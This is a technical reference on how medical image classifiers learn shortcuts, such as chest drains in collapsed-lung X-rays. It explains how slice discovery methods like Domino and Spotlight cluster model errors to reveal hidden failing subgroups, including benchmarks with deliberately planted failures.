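# Finding unlabelled shortcuts in medical image classifiers by grouping their errors

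## What a shortcut is and how grouping errors might reveal it

A medical image classifier is a program that takes an image, such as a chest X-ray, and returns a score for how likely the image is to show a given disease. Most current classifiers are neural networks. Developers train the network on many thousands of images labelled with diagnoses, then measure its performance on a test set of images not used in training. Nobody specifies which parts of the image the network should use. Training adjusts the network until its scores fit the labels, and it can use anything in the image that correlates with them.

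A shortcut is a feature the model relies on that predicts the label in the data at hand but is not a sign of the disease. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) gives as examples pen marks in photographs of skin lesions, the patient's position in X-rays used to detect COVID-19, and chest drains in X-rays of collapsed lungs. A chest drain is a tube that doctors insert through the chest wall to let trapped air out, a standard treatment for a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). Doctors have usually made the diagnosis by the time the drain is in place, so a classifier that only finds the drain scores well but does not help with diagnosis.

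An ordinary test set can fail to expose a shortcut. Developers commonly make one by splitting a single collection at random, so a pattern found throughout the training images is also found throughout the test images. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes swapped positions, because it had learned location instead of shape.

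Slice discovery methods look for shortcuts by starting from a model's errors. A slice is a set of images that share a characteristic, such as all the X-rays of women. (Radiologists also use the word for a single cross-section of a three-dimensional scan, which is unrelated.) An error slice is a slice on which the model does markedly worse than on comparable images, and a slice discovery method is an algorithm that proposes error slices without a list of attributes to check. The broader problem is called hidden stratification, meaning that performance differs between subgroups that neither the labels nor the metadata (the information stored with each image) identify. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) brought the idea into the field. It is still an open question whether slice discovery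 finds the shortcuts that matter clinically, or only those that happen to produce clusters of errors in the test data.

### Where a shortcut leaves its errors

Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues (2021), in *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs*, assembled 3,062 chest X-rays of patients lying on their backs and recorded whether each showed a collapsed lung and whether it showed a drain. A model that ignored the lungs and reported a collapse whenever a drain was present would give the following results on these images.

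| | Drain in the image | No drain in the image |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 581 images, all correct | 179 images, all missed |
| No collapsed lung | 293 images, all false alarms | 2,009 images, all correct |

The model classifies 2,590 images correctly, or 85%. Its AUROC, the usual summary measure in this literature, is also respectable. AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Counting ties as half, the drain rule scores 0.82 without using any information from the lungs.

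The correct answers don't reveal the rule either. A model that looks at the lung and a model that looks at the drain both label a collapsed lung with a drain correctly. They disagree only where the drain, or its absence, points to the wrong label. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) calls such images bias-conflicting and the rest bias-aligned. The 472 bias-conflicting images are thus the only trace of the shortcut in the error list. A real network will usually combine the drain with some evidence from the lung, so it will make more errors in those two cells but won't get every image wrong, although one algorithm that Rueckel and colleagues tested lost all ability to tell one cell from the other. Waterbirds, a benchmark outside medicine, has the same layout. Its backgrounds usually match the type of bird, and the true error slices in *CB-SLICE* (2026) are landbirds on water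 and waterbirds on land.

Whether an attribute appears to be linked to errors depends on which images are compared. Across all 2,188 images without a drain, the drain rule errs on 8%, against 34% of the images with one. Images without a drain therefore look like the safe group, even though the rule misses every collapsed lung among them. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (Liu, Bhatia and Fetit, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing only images with the same label. It counts an attribute as an error attribute if, among images with a given label, the error rate is far higher with the attribute than without it. Among images of collapsed lungs, the drain rule's error rate is 100% without a drain and zero with one.

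Grouping errors can reveal a shortcut only if the test set contains bias-conflicting images, in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. If every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain and nobody else did, a classifier that relied on drains would make no errors to group. The traces that scanners and hospitals leave in images can be almost as closely tied to the diagnosis.

### Why checking recorded attributes is not enough

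The obvious check is to compute performance separately on subsets of images defined by a recorded attribute, a property stored with the image such as sex, age, view, scanner or hospital. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises this kind of testing, which requires metadata that identify the subsets. Such metadata are often incomplete in clinical use. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Metadata*, point out that patient demographics may be missing from the imaging workflow, that hospitals may record the device inconsistently, and that formal ratings of image quality may not exist.

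Even complete records may have no field for the feature that a classifier uses as a shortcut. NIH-CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, has labels for 14 findings, which software extracted from radiologists' reports. None of these labels covered drains, so a radiologist had to add them to the test images by hand for the work of Oakden-Rayner and colleagues. Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues (2023), in *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations*, later collected about 3,500 drain annotations from non-experts. For CheXpert, a similar collection from Stanford, Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues had two data science students go through images until they had found 300 collapsed lungs with drains. People did this work because they already suspected that drains were a shortcut. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery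 in Image Classification Models*, write that a developer would have to anticipate every relevant type of failure to collect the right metadata efficiently.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe two ways experts can search without metadata. In the first, a specialist draws up a finer list of disease subtypes and labels the test set accordingly, but this catches only what the specialist thought to list. In the second, a radiologist audits the model's mistakes for a pattern. An audit can reveal unexpected problems, but it depends on what one radiologist notices and can easily miss rare groups. Automatic grouping is meant to reduce that dependence, although a person still has to review the groups.

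### From images to suspect groups in four steps

According to Olesen and colleagues, most slice discovery methods represent the images, reduce the dimensions of those representations, cluster them, and then rank the clusters by performance.

The representation is an embedding, the list of numbers a neural network uses to represent an image or a text. Most methods take it from the penultimate layer of the classifier being examined, just before the final score, where the list often has a thousand or more numbers. Images that the network processes similarly get similar lists. Other methods, such as *Domino* (2022), use a separate network trained on images together with text, so that a group can later be described in words.

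The choice of what to group images by affects what a method can find. In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) argue that training pushes networks to ignore nuisance variation, so embeddings may suppress the differences in image acquisition that cause failures. They grouped images by how the signal divides between coarse and fine detail, and found that AUROC varied more across these groups than across random groups with the same sizes and label mix. Their objection is weaker when the embedding comes from the classifier itself, because the final layer computes the score from that embedding alone, so any difference that changes the score must also change the embedding. That change may still be too faint to form a separate cluster.

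The next step is to reduce the data to fewer numbers, because clustering is generally easier in fewer dimensions. Plumb and colleagues' method, PlaneSpot, uses two dimensions. Olesen and colleagues keep 128 and train an extra layer to produce them, so that the reduction preserves information relevant to the model's predictions. A general-purpose reduction instead keeps the main variation among the images, so it may lose information about a small drain.

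For the clustering itself the most common tool is a Gaussian mixture model. It treats the data as drawn from several bell-shaped clouds of points, each with its own centre, spread and share of the data, and it adjusts the clouds until they fit the embeddings as well as possible. Every image then has a probability of belonging to each cloud. If cloud k has share wₖ and density Nₖ(u) at the embedding u, that probability is

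P(k | u) = wₖNₖ(u) / Σⱼ wⱼNⱼ(u).

An image between two clouds might have a probability of 0.7 of belonging to one and 0.3 of belonging to the other. Olesen and colleagues and Plumb and colleagues choose the number of clouds with the Bayesian information criterion, which favors a close fit but penalizes each additional cloud. Olesen and colleagues cluster diseased and healthy images separately, which keeps missed diseases apart from false alarms, as the rows of the table do.

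The methods rank the worst clusters first but define "worst" differently. PlaneSpot multiplies a cluster's error rate by its number of errors. A cluster of 10 images with 5 errors gets 2.5, while a cluster of 200 with 40 errors gets 8 and ranks higher despite its lower error rate. Olesen and colleagues use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the model's score and the true label, written as 0 or 1. AUROC would not work for their clusters because it needs both diseased and healthy images, and each cluster contains only one kind.

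Grouping the errors produces an ordered list of unnamed groups of images. *GH-ESD* (2025) notes that such groups are regions in a space of numbers rather than concepts that people understand, so someone still has to look at the images and decide what they share. A group's error rate can also overstate how often the model fails on images with the shared feature. Plumb and colleagues imagine a model that is right on 90% of pictures of zebras with people. If a method returned only the misclassified 10%, the model would appear to fail on all such pictures. To correct for this, someone has to name the feature, collect all the images that have it, and measure the error rate again.

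### What else produces an error slice

A group confirmed by that second measurement is an error slice, but a shortcut need not be the cause. The disease subtype may be rare in the training data, the labels may be wrong, the images may be of poor quality, or the disease may be harder to see in those patients.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues measured several of these effects. A network for detecting hip fractures had an AUROC of 0.994 and found 98.1% of all fractures, but only 91.1% of cervical fractures (those through the neck of the thigh bone), which made up 13% of cases, and 90.0% of fractures that a radiologist classed as subtle. In a collection of limb X-rays labelled normal or abnormal, only 60% of the images with degenerative joint disease were labelled abnormal. The AUROC for that disease was 0.76, compared with 0.91 for all abnormalities. Some of the errors counted in such a group may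 be errors in the labels, though the visible signs of the disease are also subtle. In mammography, *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* reports more missed findings where the breast tissue showed architectural distortion, a disturbance of its normal structure, even after adjusting for breast density, race and age. Rueckel and colleagues think that tilt and other image quality problems in bedside X-rays help to explain why an established algorithm did worse on their patients than in its original publication.

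These causes can occur in the same images. Collapsed lungs without a drain, the minority in the table, could also be harder to see if they were smaller. In Rueckel and colleagues' patients, however, the share of one-sided collapses under a centimetre wide was nearly the same without a drain (41%) as with one (40%). In the opposite cell, where a drain is present and the label reads "no collapsed lung", some air may remain that nobody can see on the X-ray, so a few of the false alarms may be correct.

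Slice discovery methods do not distinguish between these causes, and not all are designed to. Liu and colleagues test their method on models with three kinds of deliberately induced failure (a misleading correlation, a rare subgroup and wrong labels), and *Domino* covers the same three. A method succeeds on such a test if it finds the images on which the model fails, even if it does not identify the reason.

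### Three questions about a reported shortcut

Was the feature unknown beforehand? Did anyone show that the model used it? Does it matter for patients?

If researchers have already labelled the chest drains in a collection and a method returns a cluster full of them, it has recovered a known shortcut. This is a useful test, since a method that failed it would inspire little confidence. But the researchers knew to look for drains when they examined the cluster, and they would not know what to look for if the feature were new.

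Correlation alone doesn't show that a classifier uses a feature. Nam and colleagues trained networks on coloured digits, with colour matching the digit in 99% of the training images. A network trained to name the digit got only 50% right on a balanced test set, against 96% for one trained without the correlation. When the network was trained to name the colour instead, accuracy stayed at almost 100%. It did not rely on the digit, despite the equally strong correlation, because colour was easier to learn. A feature that is common in an error slice may likewise have no effect on the classifier's predictions. Better evidence comes from changing only that feature in the image, or balancing it across the groups being compared, and checking whether the scores or the performance gap change.

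How much a model's errors on a slice matter clinically depends on which patients are in it. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues judged the poor results on degenerative joint disease unlikely to matter, because the disease is rarely a significant or unexpected finding and seldom leads to rapid complications. They thought poor results on collapsed lungs without a drain were likely to matter, because an untreated collapse can kill, while a treated one is usually benign. A model that relies on drains to detect a collapse does better on patients who have already been diagnosed than on those who still need the diagnosis.

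## Chest drains in classifiers of collapsed lung

A classifier of collapsed lungs is most useful for patients without a chest drain, whose collapse may have gone unnoticed. *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (2020) describes a system for such patients. It scores each X-ray for a collapsed lung and for a drain, searches the radiologist's report for mention of a collapse, and picks out X-rays without a drain in which the radiologist may have missed a collapse. If the score for a collapse depends partly on the presence of a drain, the system will be weakest on collapsed lungs without a drain, which are the cases it is meant to find.

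The drain case became known through Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' work on hidden stratification. Tang, Seah and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of Line and Tube Detection Performance*, call it the classic example of the problem. The original study compared three ways of finding subgroups on which a model fails, and found the drain problem with one of them.

### Three ways to find a hidden subgroup

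Schema completion, as the study calls it, means labelling the test images using a specialist's list of subtypes. A professional body could agree on such a list and expect developers to report results for every subtype, but the list goes out of date when a new treatment leaves new marks on the images. In error auditing, a radiologist reviews the model's mistakes. Algorithmic measurement groups images automatically, usually by clustering.

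Oakden-Rayner and colleagues first tried schema completion outside medicine, on CIFAR-100. This dataset has 60,000 everyday pictures in 20 broad classes, each with five finer classes. The researchers trained a network on only the broad labels and measured its accuracy on each finer class. Accuracy on the worst finer class could be more than 30 percentage points lower than on its broad class. When they shuffled the finer labels at random within each broad class, the variation in accuracy between the groups shrank by 66% on average, so most of the original variation was not due to chance.

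Two experiments with the same pictures, neither involving a shortcut, each created a weak subgroup on purpose. Removing three quarters of the dolphins from the training data lowered accuracy on dolphins from 78% to 64%, while accuracy on all marine mammals fell by only 4 points. Giving wrong labels to a quarter of the mountains lowered accuracy by 17 points on mountains and 5 points on their broad class.

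The researchers also used schema completion on the hip fractures and limb X-rays described earlier. Metal implants made up only 11% of the abnormal limb images, yet the model detected them with an AUROC of 0.98, against 0.91 for all abnormalities. Metal is much denser than anything else on an X-ray, so it is easy to see. The researchers think that ease of recognition affects performance, as well as the number and quality of the examples. A drain is also easy to recognise, while a small untreated collapse is subtle enough that radiologists commonly miss it.

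### The audit that found the drains

Error auditing found the problem in NIH-CXR14, which had no subtypes for collapsed lung. John Zech had trained a DenseNet-121, a standard image network, on the collection to reproduce a published classifier. Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, looked through the model's false alarms and missed diagnoses and noticed that collapsed lungs without a drain were unusually common among the missed ones. Oakden-Rayner already knew the collection well from examining its images by eye for *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019), which checked how accurate the labels were. Oakden-Rayner then labelled the drains in the test set so that the results could be split by whether a drain was present.

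| | All collapsed lungs | With a drain | Without a drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Share found, at a threshold where half of the other images cause false alarms | 94% | 99% | 85% |
| Share of positive results that are correct | not given | 90% | 60% |

At that threshold, the model misses about 1 in 100 collapsed lungs with a drain and 15 in 100 without one. The last row is harder to interpret because the share of positive results that are correct also depends on how common collapsed lung is in each group.

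The overall AUROC hides the gap for a simple reason. If d is the share of collapsed lungs with a drain, and both subgroups are ranked against the same images without a collapse, then

AUROC(all) = d × AUROC(drain) + (1 − d) × AUROC(no drain).

The model looks better when the test set contains more treated patients. This can happen even when the images are well chosen. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that a test set can simply reflect the patients a hospital has, and that a regulator might approve a model based only on its overall score. They argue that regulators should not certify a model without careful testing for hidden stratification.

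In the 2019 version of the study, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues wrote that treated patients were at "much less risk" of harm from the collapse. In the 2020 version, they changed this to "almost no risk". The earlier wording is easier to defend, since a drain shows only that treatment has begun.

The gap alone does not prove that the model used the drains. The paper acknowledges that small untreated collapses are subtle, which may exaggerate the gap. Among Rueckel and colleagues' patients, collapses with and without a drain were similar in size, which counts against that explanation in their hospital, but nobody made the same comparison for the NIH images used in this paper.

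### The same gap in other collections and models

Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same type of network trained on a different collection, CheXpert. Half of the training images showed a collapsed lung. They tested the network on CheXpert and NIH-CXR14, using 300 collapsed lungs and 300 X-rays with neither a collapse nor a drain in each test, and varied only the share of collapsed lungs with a drain. With 24,000 training images, the AUROC on CheXpert was 0.85 when all the collapsed lungs had drains and 0.77 when none did. On NIH-CXR14, for which they used the radiologist's labels, the corresponding values were 0.81 and 0.66.

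The model was not trained on any NIH images, so memorising quirks of that collection cannot explain the gap there. Increasing the training set from 4,000 to 24,000 images narrowed the gap only from 10 to 8 points on CheXpert and from 17 to 16 on NIH-CXR14. These tests left out patients who have a drain but no visible collapse, for whom a model that relies on drains would raise false alarms.

In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) asked whether newer models avoid the problem. CLIP-based models learn from pairs of images and texts, here mostly X-rays and their reports, to give an image and its matching text similar embeddings. They can then classify images without being trained on a fixed set of diagnoses. To test for a collapsed lung, Sourget and colleagues compared an X-ray's embedding with those of two short phrases, one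 naming the disease and the other stating that there were no findings, and converted the two similarities into a probability.

They tested six such models on NIH-CXR14: MedCLIP, BioViL, BioViL-T, MedImageInsight, CheXzero and CXR-CLIP. Their main measure starts from the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises how many true cases a model finds and how many of its positive results are correct. Because that area is larger when a disease is common, they adjust it:

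adjusted area = 1 − log(area) / log(share of diseased images).

A random ranking scores about 0 and a perfect one scores 1. In the detailed results, five of the six models scored 0.09 to 0.30 higher on the images with drains. The exception was CXR-CLIP, although the abstract reports the gap for all six. This exception is not very reassuring, because CXR-CLIP did slightly worse than chance at detecting collapsed lung on another collection, MIMIC-CXR, with an AUROC of 0.45.

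How strongly this result suggests a shortcut depends on whether the X-rays without a collapse were also split by drain. Sourget and colleagues produced drain labels for those images too, which suggests that they were. If so, all the images in one group had drains and none in the other did, so a model that relied only on drains would rank images at chance within each group. The gap would then need another explanation, such as treated collapses being easier to see. In the tests of Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues, by contrast, such a model would score 1 when the collapses had drains and 0.5 when they did not.

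A possible counterexample is *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (Seah, Tang and colleagues, 2021), which tested a commercial classifier and has Oakden-Rayner among its co-authors. It reports an AUROC of 0.981 for simple collapsed lungs and concludes that a comprehensively trained model can be resilient in several clinically meaningful subgroups. An overall AUROC that high limits the gap between collapsed lungs with and without drains, but does not rule one out. By the formula above, if 80% of the collapsed lungs had drains and the model ranked them all perfectly, its AUROC on the rest would be 0.905. The subgroup results are therefore better evidence of resilience than the overall score.

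### How far to trust the drain labels

All these comparisons depend on labels for which X-rays show a drain, and these vary widely even for NIH-CXR14. The radiologist found drains in 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set. Olesen and colleagues, using non-expert labels collected by Cheplygina and colleagues, found them in 49.5% of the men's collapsed lungs and 42.8% of the women's, and warned about the difference. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) used labels that mark drains in 1,692 of the 2,665 collapsed lungs (63%) in NIH-CXR14's official test set.

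Part of the difference may be real, because the two sets contain different images and cannot be compared image by image. Cheplygina and colleagues left out the 1,592 images the radiologist had labelled for them, along with any others from the same patients, which kept the radiologist's labels free for testing. Their annotators, who had studied guides to tubes on chest X-rays but had no medical background, may also have missed some drains.

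Discarding doubtful images cannot explain the difference. Both annotators were certain about 3,543 of the 3,709 images. Even if all the other 166 had shown a drain, the share would have risen to at most about 52%.

Cheplygina and colleagues compared the non-expert and radiologist labels indirectly. They trained a drain detector on the non-expert labels, and their best network reached an AUROC of 0.92 on held-out images with non-expert labels and 0.90 on a held-out set labelled by the radiologist. The detector had therefore learned something that the radiologist also recognised as a drain. But AUROC depends only on how the images are ranked and can stay high when one annotator counts faint drains that another ignores, so it does not establish which share is right.

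The 80% is also hard to reconcile with the AUROCs that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report. If they ranked both subgroups against the same images, a share of 80% would give an overall AUROC of 0.91, not 0.87. A share of about 60% would fit, and the detection rates in the table imply a similar share, about 64%. Either the 80% is too high or the figures refer to somewhat different sets of images.

Drain labels made by software may also be unreliable. The non-expert labels cover only X-rays with a collapsed lung, so Sourget and colleagues trained a drain detector on them and used it to label the X-rays without a collapse. Pedersen and colleagues used the same machine-made labels, which mark a drain in 10,494 of 22,931 test images without a collapse. That share, 46%, looks implausibly high. It was 23.0% for men and 14.7% for women in the hand-labelled CheXpert images that Olesen and colleagues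 used, and 13% in the patients of Rueckel and colleagues. Nearly half of the detector's training images had drains, which may have led it to detect them too often.

The software also missed some drains. Pedersen and colleagues looked at five images and found a drain in three that the software had labelled as having none. Five images are far too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that these labels need checking.

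Mistakes in such labels can spread when people share them. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) describes a drain detector that was trained on the student labels for CheXpert and had an AUROC of 0.84 on a test set of only 60 images. The researchers ran it on all the frontal X-rays in the collection and kept only those with very high or very low scores. This should remove many of the errors, but it also favours images in which a drain is obviously present or absent. The students had already discarded images on which they could not agree.

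The evidence that a gap exists is stronger than any estimate of its size. The gap appeared with both the radiologist's labels and the students'. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) used a third source of labels. It searched the reports of MIMIC-CXR for drain terms chosen with radiologists, trained a detector on the matching X-rays and applied it to NIH-CXR14. The results closely matched those of the 2020 study. Random labelling mistakes would tend to hide a gap because they mix the two groups, but mistakes that depend on how visible the drain is could make the gap look larger or smaller. Cheplygina and colleagues themselves warn against using non-expert labels to claim that one algorithm is better than another.

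### Clustering with the answer already known

After the audit, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested whether a program could have found the same subgroup. They used k-means to cluster the model's embeddings of the test images in one class, such as all those showing a collapsed lung. K-means divides points into a chosen number of clusters, k, so that each point belongs to the cluster with the nearest centre.

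They ran the method with k set to 2, 3, 4 and 5. For each k, they compared the clusters of more than 100 images and took the two whose error rates differed most. Of these pairs, they kept the one whose centres were farthest apart. The procedure used the model's errors but not the drain labels, which they used afterwards to describe the two clusters.

A drain was visible in 17% of the images in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster. The 17% is more informative, because 84% is close to the 80% reported for collapsed lungs overall. A person who looked only at the low-error cluster would have seen little unusual. The procedure also covered only collapsed lungs, so it could not have revealed false alarms in patients with a drain and no collapse.

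The method failed on the limb X-rays. Metal implants appeared in 29% of the high-error cluster and 26% of the low-error one, even though the model detected them far more easily than other abnormalities. Degenerative joint disease, which the method needed to find because the model handled it poorly, made up 43% of the abnormal images but only 12% and 8% of the two clusters.

Clustering can separate a subgroup only if its images lie apart from the others in the embedding, and even images with drains may not. When Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues reduced their model's embeddings to two dimensions, collapsed lungs were clearly separate from the other X-rays, but collapsed lungs with and without drains overlapped. The two groups might still separate in the full embedding, since reducing it to two dimensions discards information. However, a model can perform quite differently on two groups that do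 not form obvious clusters.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe their procedure as a first attempt, tuned only coarsely. They leave open whether the clusters would help anyone find clinically important subgroups, and allow that automatic methods may never contribute much, leaving the work to slow human review. They did not report showing the clusters to anyone unaware of the drains. A radiologist looking through X-rays had first connected the missed diagnoses with the missing drains, and the clusters were then judged against that radiologist's labels. Olesen and colleagues later found the drains with a more elaborate method, but by then the shortcut was well known.

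## Domino and failures planted in chest X-ray models

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues could check their clusters against only a few known subgroups, too few to estimate how often such a method works. *Domino* reports tests on more than a thousand models trained with known weaknesses, measuring how many of those weaknesses a slice discovery method could recover. The paper also introduces its own method, called Domino, and later medical work has used both the method's design and the paper's tests. The method represents images as embeddings, groups them into slices, and describes each slice in words (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022, *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*).

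### Embeddings that come from images and text

Domino takes its embeddings from a separate image-text network instead of the classifier being examined. For everyday photographs, the researchers used CLIP, a network trained on 400 million image-text pairs. CLIP is likely to represent X-rays poorly, so the researchers trained two more networks on chest X-rays and radiologists' reports from MIMIC-CXR. One followed ConVIRT, an existing training method for medical images, and the other, MIMIC-CLIP, adapted CLIP's training method. The training images came from 70% of the patients, and none of these patients appeared in the data for slice discovery.

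Domino gets its embeddings from a separate network, so it needs only the classifier's predictions. A hospital could use it on a commercial product without access to the product's internals. However, the embeddings depend on what the texts mention, and the researchers assume that the reports mention features that might be correlated with the disease. If radiologists seldom write about a feature, training on their reports does little to make the network represent it, and images that share the feature may not have similar embeddings.

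Domino then shortens long embeddings to 128 numbers, mainly for speed. It does this with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the images vary most. Olesen and colleagues adopted 128 from Domino for their own method, although they got comparable results with 10.

### A mixture model that includes the errors

An ordinary Gaussian mixture model groups images by their embeddings alone, so a group can contain correct and incorrect predictions in any proportion. One possible remedy is to add the classifier's loss, which measures how far a prediction is from the true label, to the embedding as one more number. The Domino researchers found that this often fails, probably because the other numbers outweigh the loss.

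Instead, they gave each slice two more properties besides its cloud of embeddings: how often its images have each true label, and how often the classifier predicts each label. For image i, let zᵢ be the embedding, yᵢ the true label and ŷᵢ the prediction. If slice j has share wⱼ and density Nⱼ, the method looks for the slices that maximise

log-likelihood = Σᵢ log Σⱼ wⱼ Nⱼ(zᵢ) P(yᵢ | j)^γ P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ.

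Multiplying the terms assumes that the embedding, label and prediction are independent within a slice. Expectation-maximisation fits the slices by alternating between two steps. The first computes each image's probability of belonging to each slice by dividing that slice's product by the sum of the products for all slices. The second refits every slice to the images, weighted by those probabilities.

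The exponent γ (gamma) sets how much the label and prediction count compared with the embedding. At γ = 0 neither has any effect, and the model is an ordinary Gaussian mixture model. As γ rises, the errors within each slice become more alike in kind, but the images may otherwise have less in common.

Suppose the classifier misses a collapsed lung, so the label is positive and the prediction negative. Two equally common slices could contain the image.

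| | Slice A | Slice B |
|---|---|---|
| Density at the image's embedding | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| P(label positive) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| P(predicted positive) | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| P(predicted negative) | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Probability that the image belongs, γ = 0 | 67% | 33% |
| Probability that the image belongs, γ = 1 | 20% | 80% |

With γ = 0, only the densities matter, so the image goes to slice A, where the density is twice as high. With γ = 1, the product is 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0018 for A and 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.0072 for B, so the image moves to B, the slice where the classifier usually misses the disease.

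Real embeddings need a larger γ because densities in 128 dimensions differ by far more than a factor of two. Suppose both clouds have the same spread, and in every dimension the image lies 1 standard deviation from the centre of A and 1.1 from the centre of B. The density is then about 690,000 times higher in A. At γ = 1, B's eightfold advantage on the prediction is too small to offset this difference. At γ = 10, that advantage becomes 8¹⁰, about a billion, so Domino assigns the image to B.

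The researchers set γ to 10 in their experiments, while the code examples that Eyuboglu and colleagues give in their introduction use 20 and 40. They advise lowering γ when the slices look incoherent and raising it when the classifier does well on them. Someone has to look at the images to judge whether a slice is coherent. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, call the setting hard to tune.

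The starting point also separates different kinds of error, because each initial slice consists almost entirely of one combination of label and prediction, such as missed disease or false alarms. Domino fits 25 slices and returns those with the largest difference between the rate of positive labels and the rate of positive predictions. In the example, A has no difference and B has a large one (0.9 against 0.2), so Domino would return B. Because the ranking compares averages, a slice with equal numbers of missed cases and false alarms would show no difference even if every prediction in it were wrong, although the starting point and a high γ make such a mixture unlikely.

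### Putting a slice into words

To describe a slice, Domino averages the embeddings of the slice's images and subtracts the average embedding of its most common class. The remainder represents what sets these images apart from others with the same label. Domino compares it with the embeddings of a large stock of phrases and returns the closest. For chest X-rays, the stock was 159,830 texts from MIMIC-CXR reports.

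Eyuboglu and colleagues applied Domino to a standard image classifier used to detect cars, in which nobody had planted a weakness. The classifier had an AUROC of 0.998, and its 155 errors showed no obvious pattern. One of Domino's slices contained 15 images, mostly cars that the classifier had missed, and the slice's descriptions suggested photographs taken from inside a car. Other slices contained racing cars and police vehicles. The images in another slice seemed to have nothing in common.

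The researchers scored the descriptions only on everyday photographs. The name of the planted slice, or a synonym, ranked first for 35% of the rare slices, 41% of the correlation slices and 39% of the mislabelled ones. For X-rays, they show two examples of each kind, with both accurate and inaccurate phrases, but give no success rate. Untreated collapsed lungs may be especially hard to describe this way, because their distinguishing feature is the absence of a drain.

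### Spotlight, the main alternative

Domino's mixture model grew out of an earlier method, Spotlight, which d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, designed to search directly for a region where the loss is high. It works in the embedding space of the classifier's own last layer. An image at the centre μ of the region gets a weight of 1, and the weight falls to zero at the edge:

kᵢ = max(1 − τ‖xᵢ − μ‖², 0).

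Here xᵢ is the image's embedding and τ controls how narrow the region is. Spotlight adjusts μ and τ to make the weighted average loss as high as possible, while keeping the total weight above a minimum so that the region can't shrink to the single image with the highest loss. d'Eon and colleagues tried minimums from 0.1% to 10% of the data and chose 2% for images, because smaller regions had no visible theme and larger ones were too broad. To find another region, Spotlight reduces the losses of images it has already covered and searches again.

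Domino groups all the images, whereas Spotlight leaves out the regions where the classifier does well. Spotlight also measures errors only by their loss, which can be equally high for a missed disease and a false alarm, so one region may contain both.

d'Eon and colleagues tried Spotlight on a classifier trained on about 6,000 chest X-rays labelled as pneumonia or healthy. It returned one group of images with a letter "R" at the side and another with very high contrast. An "R" on an X-ray could well be a shortcut, but the researchers did not test whether the classifier used it. They were not convinced that Spotlight had helped, since both features were easy to see simply by looking at the images with the highest loss. They also had no training in radiology and could not tell whether the other groups had something medical in common.

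They also suspected that Spotlight would have trouble with shortcuts. If a bird classifier relies on the background, its embeddings mostly represent the background, and a region of the embedding space cannot separate landbirds on water from waterbirds on water. The drain rule from the start of this reference would cause the same problem. Suppose the embedding recorded only whether a drain was present. The images with drains would form one group with an error rate of 34%, and those without would form another with an error rate of 8%. Spotlight would pick the group with drains and find the false alarms among treated patients, but the missed collapses would stay hidden among 2,009 correctly classified healthy lungs. Domino avoids this by taking the true label into account.

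### How the researchers planted the failures

Nobody has a complete list of the slices on which an ordinary model does badly, so nobody can count how many a method misses. The Domino researchers avoided this problem by deliberately building weaknesses, called planted failures, into models.

Eyuboglu and colleagues explain the procedure with photographs of celebrities. They selected 30,000 photographs in which wearing a necktie had a correlation of 0.8 with wearing glasses, and trained a model on them to detect neckties. The model correctly rejected 99.1% of people without a necktie, but only about half of those who wore glasses. They then ran Domino without giving it the labels for glasses. The ten highest-ranked photographs in one of its slices all showed people with glasses and no necktie.

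The full benchmark has three kinds of planted slice. A rare slice is a subgroup that makes up 1% to 10% of its class in the training data. In a mislabelled slice, 1% to 30% of the subgroup's labels are wrong. A correlation slice, which corresponds most closely to a shortcut, comes from a correlation of 0.2 to 0.8 between the class and another attribute. These strengths are realistic, since the correlation between a drain and a collapsed lung works out at 0.61 in the patients of Rueckel and colleagues.

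| Number of trained models | Rare | Correlation | Mislabelled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | 177 | 520 | 287 | 984 |
| Chest X-rays (MIMIC-CXR) | 15 | 176 | 30 | 221 |
| EEG (recordings of brain activity) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |

These make 1,235 settings, each with a dataset, a trained model and labels for the planted slice. Planting does not always work, so the researchers counted a model only if its accuracy was at least 10 percentage points lower inside the slice than outside it. The benchmark therefore leaves out shortcuts that lower accuracy only slightly in the test data.

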